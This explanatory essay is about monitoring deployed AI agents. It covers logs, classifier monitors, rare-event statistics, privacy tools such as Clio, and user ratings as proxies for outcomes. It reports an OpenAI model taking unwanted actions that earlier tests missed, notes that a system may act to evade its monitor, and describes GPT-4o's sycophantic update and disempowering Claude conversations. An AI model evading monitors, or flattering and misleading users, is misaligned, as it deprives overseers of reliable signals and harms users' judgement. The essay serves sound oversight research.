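Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) analysed US airline data from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*. They found that airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of danger. An AI developer should probably expect to do worse, since commercial aviation has an exceptional safety record and decades of practice at investigating what goes wrong.

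How much an organisation learns from what happens to it depends partly on what its leaders emphasise. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on a study of NASA in which people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when the organisation stressed the project's significance.

### Air strikes judged from the air

The US-led coalition that fought Islamic State in Iraq had plenty of experience, detailed records and a formal process for reviewing mistakes. But its staff mostly could not visit the places its aircraft bombed, and its assessors relied heavily on strike logs and aerial video. By the coalition's count in 2017, 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157.

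The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal compared this figure with their own findings in *The Uncounted*, published in the *New York Times Magazine* in November 2017. They visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, soon after Islamic State had lost the territory. To calculate a rate, they tried to identify every air strike in three areas, instead of starting from allegations, and found 103. They interviewed survivors, witnesses and local officials, photographed bomb fragments, studied satellite images and looked for military targets nearby. They also gave the coordinates and date ranges to the coalition's analysts. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes had killed civilians, 31 times the coalition's figure.

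Chance alone can't explain a gap that large. If the 103 strikes were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, and even the low end, 12%, would be nearly twenty times the coalition's 0.6%. But Khan and Gopal did not sample strikes at random from the whole country. Strikes in towns and city districts probably kill civilians more often than strikes on remote positions, so the ratio for the whole campaign may have been lower than 31.

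A spokesman for US Central Command said the coalition was conducting one of the most precise air campaigns in military history. That could be true of the weapons even if the coalition chose the wrong targets. In September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed Basim Razzo's home in Mosul and his brother's house next door, killing four members of the family. The coalition posted the video online and described the target as a car-bomb facility. The bombs had hit the intended buildings, but the coalition was wrong about who was inside.

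Khan later obtained the military's assessments of 1,311 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. She reported in *The New York Times* in December 2021 that investigators had visited the strike site in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two. Central Command replied that mistakes happen even with the best technology, and that it tries to learn from them. The following month, the US defence secretary ordered an overhaul. The resulting plan, published in August 2022, set up a centre for civilian protection and called for a standard way of investigating harm and better use of information from outside the military. By March 2025, news organisations were reporting that the Pentagon planned to close the centre.

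An internal review can't reveal facts that are missing from the records it examines. If the video showed no civilians because they were indoors, a second analyst watching the same video would not see them either. The retailer's staff could reread all 4,000 refusals and find every case in which the agent misapplied the policy, but they couldn't tell which kettles were cracked.

### Reasons not to look

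Cost is one reason organisations don't go and check. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that comprehensive monitoring was expensive, especially for long agent tasks and wherever a human has to review the results, and that qualified staff were hard to hire. One participant had seen an organisation take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

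Checking past decisions can also create new obligations. Suppose the retailer re-examines 400 of its 4,000 refusals for $10 each and finds that 40 were wrong. It has spent $4,000 to learn that it probably owes about 400 customers $60 each, or $24,000. It also has a document showing that it knew, which a customer's lawyer might ask for. If it hadn't checked, it would have kept the $28,000, at least for a while. A developer in the same position may also have to fix the model and explain the fault to its other customers. Workshop participants said that organisations often have no plan for handling the anomalies that monitoring finds, which gives managers another reason to put off checking.

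Participants described competition as a further obstacle, because developers want to release products quickly, even for high-consequence uses, and customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring. The people harmed are often not the ones paying. A refused customer, for example, has no contract with the model's developer and can't switch to another developer. Participants also saw little incentive to report incidents, and Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that lists legal exposure and trade secrets as reasons to keep information private.

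This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because a manager may fund the monitoring that is cheap and uses data already to hand. Participants called this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good. An organisation can do a lot of monitoring this way and still learn very little about refused customers.

### Reasons to look

The same pressures can also encourage an organisation to look for faults. In the example above, suppose each wrongly refused customer would otherwise have brought the retailer $100 in future profit. The 400 wrong refusals then cost it $40,000 for every 10,000 requests, unless it finds and corrects the fault. Spending $28,000 once to find the fault and repay the customers would be a good investment, even for a retailer that didn't care about fairness.

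Liability, too, can either discourage or encourage monitoring. A record of a known fault may help a claimant, but a company that finds the fault after 400 cases will face fewer claims than one that finds it after 40,000. A court or regulator may also be harder on a company that had good reason to check and chose not to. Business customers can also give developers a commercial reason to monitor, for example if a bank won't buy an agent without evidence of how its past decisions turned out. Complaints from NIST participants about customers' reluctance to pay suggest that this demand was still too weak.

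Reputation gives a company a reason to look for errors mainly when it expects somebody else to find them if it doesn't. An airline can't hide a crash, and a retailer knows that its customers' banks will notice a large number of disputes. The incentive is much weaker when a customer gives up quietly, because nobody else is likely to discover that the agent was wrong. In Iraq, the Pentagon ordered its overhaul after journalists visited the sites and published what they found.

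## Logs and the search for rare events

An organisation looking for its system's mistakes usually starts with the logs, because it already has them. It can find some mistakes, such as a misread date, from the logs alone. Other mistakes do not appear there, and mistakes that do appear may occur in only a few dozen sessions out of a million.

### What a useful log contains

A record of an agent's conversation is not enough, because it leaves out tool calls, the commands the agent sends to other software. The refund agent's owner would want to record at least the following.

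| What to record | In a refund case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's message and photograph, the order record, the policy text | What information the agent had |
| Tool calls | The command to pay $60 | What the agent tried to do |
| Responses received | "Accepted", or an error | Whether the other system reported success |
| Times | When each message and command went out | The order of events |
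| Versions | The model, its instructions and the policy in force | Which change came just before a fault |
| Permissions | The agent may pay up to $200 without a clerk | Whether the agent stayed within its authority |
| Shared identifier | One case number for the chat, the payment, the parcel and any dispute | Which records belong to the same case |

Logs can easily omit the responses an agent receives from other systems. Suppose the agent tells a customer "I've refunded your $60", but the payment system has returned an error. The conversation alone looks like a success, but if the log includes the error, the retailer can search for every session in which the agent said it had issued a refund and no payment went through. It can find the deadline mistake from the cracked kettle case in the same way if the log includes the order date, the delivery date and the wording of the policy.

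Recording versions helps only if somebody compares them with the results. Leest and colleagues found that teams stored the versions of their code and settings but had no automatic way to match a new version to a sudden change in the model's output. One participant described "a pretty busy two weeks" spent tracing a fault to a changed data-import setting. A mistaken setting can also be technically valid, in which case the software takes the wrong actions without showing an error message.

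A shared identifier is probably the hardest item to get. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that logging is difficult when the parts of a system run on different infrastructure. For example, if the refund agent sends the photograph to another company's agent for checking, the two companies may use different case numbers, and their clocks may not be synchronized.

Even a complete log shows only what the connected systems recorded. If the payment system returns "accepted", the retailer knows the system accepted the instruction, but the bank may send the money back the next day because the customer has closed her account. If the agent refused, the log may also contain its explanation, which is good evidence of what the agent wrote but weaker evidence of why it refused. The log is poor evidence if the agent can edit it.

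### Two identical logs

In a hypothetical case, two customers buy the same kettle. On 7 July, each uses the same words to request a refund because the kettle arrived cracked. Both order records contain a delivery scan dated 3 June. The policy allows 30 days from delivery, so the agent refuses both requests as four days late. It doesn't mention which date it used, and neither customer writes back. Apart from the names and order numbers, the two logs are identical.

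The first customer did receive her kettle on 3 June, so the agent was right to refuse her request. The second customer's driver scanned the parcel at the depot by mistake and delivered it a week later. That customer was still within the limit, and the agent was wrong to refuse her.

A monitor that reads only the logs can't separate the two cases. If it flags 30% of refusals that look like this, it will flag 30% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. Let L stand for the contents of the log:

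P(flag | L, refusal wrong) = P(flag | L, refusal right)

For such cases, the monitor's detection rate (the share of harmful cases it flags) equals its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases it flags), so it does no better than picking at random. The retailer needs a fact from outside the log, such as where the driver's van was at the time of the scan.

### How developers read a million sessions

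Now suppose many retailers use the agent and it handles a million sessions, each covering one customer's case from the first message to the last action. In 100 of these sessions, the agent does harm that shows in the log, such as promising a refund it never pays. How would the developer find those 100 sessions?

The simplest way to search logs is to read a random sample. This works well for common faults, since one that affects 5% of sessions will turn up about 50 times in 1,000. But if only 100 sessions in a million are harmful, someone who reads 1,000 at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing even one of them. For a 95% chance, the developer would have to read about 30,000. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and would turn up about three harmful sessions on average.

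Developers therefore use a classifier, often another language model, to read every session and assign it a category and a severity. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI uses such a system to monitor its internal coding agents. The system reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and alerts staff to suspicious ones. OpenAI says the system covered tens of millions of sessions in five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the agents. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level.

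At most about one session in 10,000 led to a moderate alert, which is few enough for people to read. There were no top-level alerts, which could mean either that no serious cases occurred or that the monitor missed them.

The classifier may also need to consider a whole session at once. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed to work on its own for long periods, after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed. The post explains that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. For example, a classifier that checks refunds one at a time could approve three $60 payments for the same kettle.

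OpenAI then built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. But the model may not repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, and OpenAI doesn't give a detection rate.

People then review the sessions the classifier flags. Some of the teams Leest and colleagues interviewed had so many false alarms that important problems became harder to spot. One team responded by treating a change as important only if several signals moved together. Its alerts became more reliable, but a rule like this can miss a problem that affects only one signal.

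A reviewer who confirms a case has to escalate it to someone who can act. The developer's staff can't pay the customer, so they have to tell the retailer. If the fault may be widespread, they also have to tell someone with the authority to pause the agent or change the model.

### Summaries instead of transcripts

A developer may not want its staff to read customers' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to learn from conversations without people reading them. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers together, and another model gives each group a title and a short description. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A final check removes any group whose description still contains private information,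 and analysts see only the groups that remain.

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a random sample of a million real conversations, web and mobile app development accounted for more than 10%.

Clio also helped Anthropic find patterns of misuse. It found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated operation. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and it then ran Clio to look for problems that nobody had predicted.

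But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio covers only conversations and can't show what people did afterwards. They also say it isn't useful for finding a rare single case, however serious. A minimum group size protects privacy but also hides small groups of harmful cases. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum and allows a few authorised staff to trace results to accounts. Even then, the refusal based on the depot scan would probably end up with thousands of correct decisions in a group called something like "Handle refund requests".

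Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group used roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations it studied involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The Oxford group found that users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed.

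METR estimated how much time coding agents save by comparing how long tasks took with AI to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without it. Because those estimates could have been badly wrong, METR also tested Claude on tasks from an earlier study that had recorded developers' actual times, and found that the estimates correlated with them. This is stronger evidence than a model's judgement alone because it includes a measurement from outside the log.

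The researchers could not read the conversations, which made errors hard to catch. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, but its users are more casual and creative than Claude's. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had made them misleading.

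Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns against using these groups to measure how common a harm is. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will do so, however small the problem. Descriptions also tend to be exaggerated, so ordinary legal guidance may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". In the original tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description, but those tests covered only the conversations' topics, not how well the model behaved. The three studies left out business and API customers, so they could not have included a retailer's refund agent.

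OpenAI publishes similar statistics under the name Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) uses a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026, from accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. OpenAI removes personal information from the messages before classifiers sort them, and its researchers don't read the text. According to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, OpenAI's research has a further safeguard: some queries run in a secure environment that returns results only for groups of 100 or more users.

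Signals measures who uses ChatGPT, where and for what. For example, OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* compares 144 countries by their change in rank for messages per person and identifies multimedia as the fastest-growing use. These figures are useful for planning a training programme, but they don't show whether ChatGPT's answers were right or what people did with them.

### The arithmetic of rare events

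Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is with classifiers that sort every conversation into fixed categories. But even a very good classifier has trouble with rare events.

In the earlier example of a million sessions with 100 harmful ones, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag 90 of the harmful sessions. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 flagged sessions would be harmful.

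This can still be a good use of reviewers' time. If they spend five minutes on each of the 1,090 sessions, they find 90 harmful ones in about 91 hours. If they spent the same time reading sessions at random, they would probably find none.

The developer could reduce the work with a second classifier. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, about 131 sessions remain, and 62% of them are harmful. But the developer now misses 19 of the 100 harmful sessions instead of 10.

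What if the developer wants to know how many harmful sessions there were, without paying anyone to read the flagged ones? Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let p be the share of sessions that the monitor flags, h the share that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The flagged sessions are a mixture of harmful and harmless ones:

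p = d × h + f × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

h = (p − f) / (d − f)

With 1,090 flags in a million sessions, p is 0.00109. The estimate is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.0001, which matches the true rate of 100 sessions in a million.

The estimate depends on the small difference between p and f. If the developer believes the false-alarm rate is 0.10% but it is actually slightly higher or lower, the estimate will be wrong.

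| True false-alarm rate | Sessions flagged | Developer's estimate of harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 990 | −11 |
| 0.10% | 1,090 | 100 |
| 0.11% | 1,190 | 211 |

If the true rate is 0.11%, the monitor flags one more harmless session in every 10,000, and the estimate roughly doubles. If the true rate is 0.09%, the estimate is negative. There are 100 harmful sessions in all three cases.

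To measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer would have to run the monitor on about 380,000 sessions already known to be harmless. The rate may then change when the developer updates the model or when customers start asking about different things, such as Christmas presents. Even if the developer knew both rates exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms could move the estimate by about 70 in either direction.

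It is better to have people read the flagged sessions. If they correctly identify the 90 real cases, the developer still needs to know the detection rate but no longer needs the false-alarm rate. Dividing 90 by the detection rate of 0.9 gives a total of 100 real cases.

### When the detection rate is unknown

Ninety confirmed cases would mean 200 harmful sessions if the monitor detected 45% of them, and 1,000 if it detected 9%. To measure the detection rate, the developer needs to know about harmful sessions that the monitor missed.

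To test its monitor, a developer could write harmful sessions and count how many the monitor flags, but this only covers harms that its staff have thought of. It could also compare the monitor's flags with problems that users or staff report, though people only report problems they notice.

The developer can also have reviewers read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. Suppose they spend over 800 hours reading 10,000 of these sessions and find nothing wrong. At the 95% confidence level, the rest could still include about 300 harmful sessions, so the monitor's detection rate could be as low as 23%.

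Anthropic used Clio to compare its safety classifiers with another model's judgement. The model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and Tamkin and colleagues compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The classifiers had wrongly flagged harmless conversations about job applications and Dungeons & Dragons, and had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

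This comparison helped Anthropic find weaknesses in its classifiers. But the researchers treated the model's score as the correct answer, and both the model and the classifiers took the same conversations as input. Their results could match perfectly even if both missed every harm that happened after the conversations ended.

Suppose the million sessions contain another 400 harmful ones, all wrong refusals like the one based on the depot scan. In the logs they look just like correct refusals, so the monitor flags them only at its false-alarm rate and probably flags none. It still flags about 1,090 sessions in total, and reviewers still confirm 90. Every test that uses only the logs still gives a detection rate of 90%, although the true rate is 18%.

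A system may also act to evade its monitor. A detection rate measured on its ordinary behaviour will then be too high.

### How long to keep the logs

Suppose the retailer discovers on 1 July that its agent has been counting the refund deadline from the wrong date since 1 January, and has wrongly refused 40 refunds a month as a result. If the retailer has kept its logs, it can find all 240 customers and pay them. If it deletes logs after 30 days, it can find only about 40, and the other 200 may never learn that they are owed money.

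Companies have a strong reason to keep logs because they can't know in advance which old records they will need. Developers that found past incidents in their 2026 reviews could do so only because they still had the records. Some laws now require companies to keep logs for a minimum period.

However, the developer would be storing 999,900 harmless sessions to find 100 harmful ones. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Thieves could steal these conversations, a court could order the developer to hand them over, or the developer could find a new use for them. Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that Anthropic would train its models on users' chats and extend its retention period to five years, unless users opted out. Once a developer deletes a conversation, users no longer have to trust its security or its future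 managers to protect it. Keeping the logs also wouldn't reveal the 400 wrong refusals that look like correct ones, so the benefit may be smaller than it seems.

Summaries reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio that contained artificial medical chats, and recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. The share fell when Clio processed more chats at once. In a separate audit, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify people from the results of its 2026 studies, and they failed. Anthropic considers attacks like the one in *CLIOPATRA* possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues disagree, and argue that the audit should have assumed a stronger attacker.

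They also doubt that Clio can be safe without a formal privacy guarantee, such as a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published results. Tamkin and colleagues found such guarantees difficult to apply to written descriptions. A more basic problem for monitoring is that if one conversation can't noticeably change the results, nobody can use them to find one wrongly refused customer.

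A retailer can avoid part of the conflict by keeping some fields longer than others. The case number, dates, amount, model version and decision reveal much less than the conversation does, and they would be enough to find all 240 customers in the deadline example. The retailer could keep these fields for years and delete the messages and photographs once the customer can no longer dispute the payment. These short records would not be anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that times and details of activity can help outsiders identify a user. The retailer also could not recheck a misread photograph after deleting it. It could keep a random 1% of full transcripts for longer, which would help with common faults, but the sample would include, on average, only one of the 100 harmful sessions in a million.

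## User reactions as stand-ins for outcomes

A developer that can't see an outcome usually measures something else in its place, and users' reactions are the easiest thing to measure. People rate an answer, complain, ask again, leave without responding, or report in a survey that the system saved them time. For example, a retailer that doesn't know which refusals were wrong could use the share of customers who click thumbs-up after the agent's decision as a stand-in for the share of decisions that were correct.

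### What makes a stand-in valid

A stand-in is valid for choosing between two versions of a system only if it moves with the outcome when the system changes. People usually defend a stand-in by showing that it correlates with the outcome, which is not enough for this purpose. For example, the retailer might check some old decisions and find that customers clicked thumbs-up far more often when the agent was right. That finding would not show whether ratings can help it choose between two versions of the agent.

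Say 1,000 customers rate the current agent, which decided 800 of their cases correctly. The retailer then tries a warmer version, which apologises and explains itself at length but gets only 700 of 1,000 cases right.

| | Current agent | Warmer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 800 | 700 |
| Thumbs-up after a right decision | 640 (80%) | 630 (90%) |
| Thumbs-up after a wrong decision | 60 (30%) | 180 (60%) |
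| All thumbs-up | 700 (70%) | 810 (81%) |

Customers rate right decisions more highly than wrong ones with both versions of the agent. But when the retailer switches to the new version, approval rises by 11 points while the share of right decisions falls by 10, so relying on the ratings would lead it to keep the worse version.

Let r be the share of decisions that are right, a the share of right decisions that get a thumbs-up, and b the share of wrong decisions that get one. The overall thumbs-up rate is:

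T = a × r + b × (1 − r)

If a new version doesn't change a or b, T changes by (a − b) times the change in r, so ratings rise and fall with r as long as a is larger than b. The warmer agent also raised a and b, because customers liked its manner. The retailer can therefore trust ratings only when a change affects them solely through the quality of the decisions. It can't establish this from old records, which give a and b only for the old agent, so it would also have to verify some of the new agent's decisions.

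### Irregular heartbeats

Doctors once relied on a stand-in that failed this test when treating heart patients. After a heart attack, frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are a sign that a patient may die suddenly. The Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* reports that doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats without verified evidence that doing so prevented sudden death.

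The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs reduced deaths. The researchers enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment already seemed to work for everyone in the trial. They then randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

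Irregular heartbeats were a real warning sign, but the drugs suppressed them while raising the risk of death in some other way, which the researchers could not explain. Milder problems, such as fainting and heart failure, were about as common on placebo as on the drugs, so watching for those would not have warned doctors either.

The result applies to particular drugs and patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors later extended it to people with heart conditions that the trial had not covered. Similarly, a stand-in can be valid for one change and invalid for another. Better ratings probably mean that more customers got their money if the retailer has repaired a broken payment link, but they may not mean that if it has rewritten the agent's apologies.

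### Silence, complaints and retries

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied how often users react when something goes wrong, using 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had AI models label each conversation, and the models identified some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible failures, with signs such as a complaint or correction, and 9% were mixed. The most common pattern was "the walkaway", in which the user left abruptly without explanation.

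The 79% probably overstates how passive people are. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so the transcript couldn't include an objection to the answer. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the one-message requests and found far fewer failures, most of them still invisible. But the original users never saw the new answers, so they couldn't react to them. The labels are also a model's judgement of the text, so the researchers don't know what happened to anyone afterwards.

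Even at the 50% figure, silence is a poor sign of success. A retailer might count a session as resolved if the customer doesn't write again. The retailer could then improve its score by using an agent that makes customers give up sooner.

Complaint counts have a similar weakness. A retailer can reduce complaints by making better decisions, but also by hiding the complaint form or wording refusals so confidently that customers don't argue. Some customers also complain about correct refusals, while others say nothing about wrong ones. An individual complaint can still be a valuable incident report, even when the total is a bad measure of performance.

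Developers may also count retries and corrections as failures, but these depend heavily on the user. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had a model rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 conversations. Failures appeared in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. But the skilled users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often at complex ones. They also pushed back when an answer was wrong, so 59% of their failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled.

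Multiplying these figures gives a visible failure in about 38% of the skilled users' conversations and 3% of the others'. If the share of skilled users doubled from 10% to 20%, with all the rest unskilled, the overall rate of visible failures would rise from about 6% to 10% even if the system treated each person as before. Part of the contrast between the groups comes from the method, because the model counted pushing back as evidence of skill. Regardless, a developer that discouraged people from correcting its system would see fewer retries and might mistake the drop for an improvement in the system.

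Some users in the collection aren't people. The researchers estimate that over 200,000 conversations came from what looks like an automated agent in a gaming group chat.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI used ratings both to train an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and to help decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

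OpenAI trains such a model partly by scoring its responses with several reward signals and adjusting it towards responses that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it gave no figures separating their effects.

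Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

The A/B test may have measured preference correctly, since people probably did prefer the new model. But the new reward signal had trained the model to earn good ratings, so good ratings in the test could not be an independent check. Random assignment lets a developer measure how a change affects ratings, but it doesn't make ratings a valid stand-in for whether the model helped.

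OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. User feedback had contributed to the mistake, and it also helped OpenAI notice it, although OpenAI doesn't specify which feedback was decisive.

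In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help, because users probably tire of flattery, but long-term satisfaction is also a stand-in for outcomes. Someone who quits a good job on a chatbot's advice may stay pleased with the chatbot for months. OpenAI later committed to a more direct remedy, blocking a release over testers' concerns even when A/B results look good.

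### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm that users might not notice. They studied what they call disempowerment, in which a person forms false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Their main sample was 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used Clio and had models rate each relevant conversation.

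A transcript seldom shows what a person did next or what they truly value. The researchers therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when Claude agreed with a user that colleagues were conspiring against them. The most common severe form, in which a conversation could distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample.

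Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some said they had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to mention it. They also could not follow a person from one conversation to the next.

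Classifier errors could instead inflate the rates. If the model wrongly flagged regret in one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would produce about 150 false cases, more than half of the roughly 270 it found. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but that doesn't establish the false-alarm rate for events this rare.

The researchers also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of these users had noticed the harm and expressed regret.

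These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. A further experiment came closer to testing the effect of changing the system. The researchers had Claude generate 3,600 artificial conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers, and had Claude write up to 32 responses to each. They then picked the response scored highest by a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use such models in training. Choosing responses this way changed the share of disempowering answers little. A developer could therefore raise this score considerably without reducing disempowerment.

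### Believed and measured speed

Users' accounts of their own success can be wrong even when the users are experts with no reason to mislead anyone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR in early 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

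The effect on working time is:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The trial also relied on programmers to report their own hours, but it asked them how long a task they had just done had taken. To judge how much AI had helped, they also had to estimate how long the same task would have taken without it. People seem to be much worse at making that estimate.

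The result comes from programmers who knew their projects extremely well and used tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers. Ten of the programmers had been in the first trial, and their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

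METR considers these figures unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR thinks programmers were likely getting more benefit from AI by early 2026 than in the first trial, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. A trial can lose its advantage over a survey if participants choose which outcomes the researchers see.

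Gains reported in surveys are much larger. METR (2026) reported that the median respondent estimated AI had made their work three times as fast. Estimates of the change in the work's value were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. If so, what people have read can change their answers even when their work hasn't changed.

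The amount of code can also be a misleading measure of output. Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that a line of new code is as good and as concise as a line of old code, but AI tools might change both. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

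### When operational data can support a claim

Developers and regulators collect a lot of data to keep systems running or to comply with rules, but reusing it to compare systems often gives misleading results. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with self-driving cars. Companies testing such cars in California have had to report disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stops driving. A company that tests on quiet roads may report fewer disengagements than one that tests in busy streets, even if its cars are worse. US crash reports have no consistent record of miles driven, so a company's higher crash count may simply reflect having more cars on the road.

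The researchers propose an "evaluation contract", which means starting with the claim and writing down the conditions the data must meet to support it. They identify five mismatches to rule out. In the table below, the retailer wants to claim that its new agent wrongly refuses fewer customers than the old one.

| Mismatch | How it could arise | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Construct (the thing measured) | The retailer counts complaints, but many wrongly refused customers don't complain | Evidence that complaints move with wrong refusals |
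| Exposure | Complaints fell from 80 to 50, but refusals fell from 4,000 to 2,000, so the rate rose from 2% to 2.5% | A rate per refusal |
| Domain | The new agent handled only cheap kitchen goods | Similar cases, or a narrower claim |
| Capture | The new chat window has no complaint button | The same way of collecting complaints for both agents |
| Governance | The agent's developer chose the comparison and holds all the data | Disclosure of those choices, and ideally an independent check |

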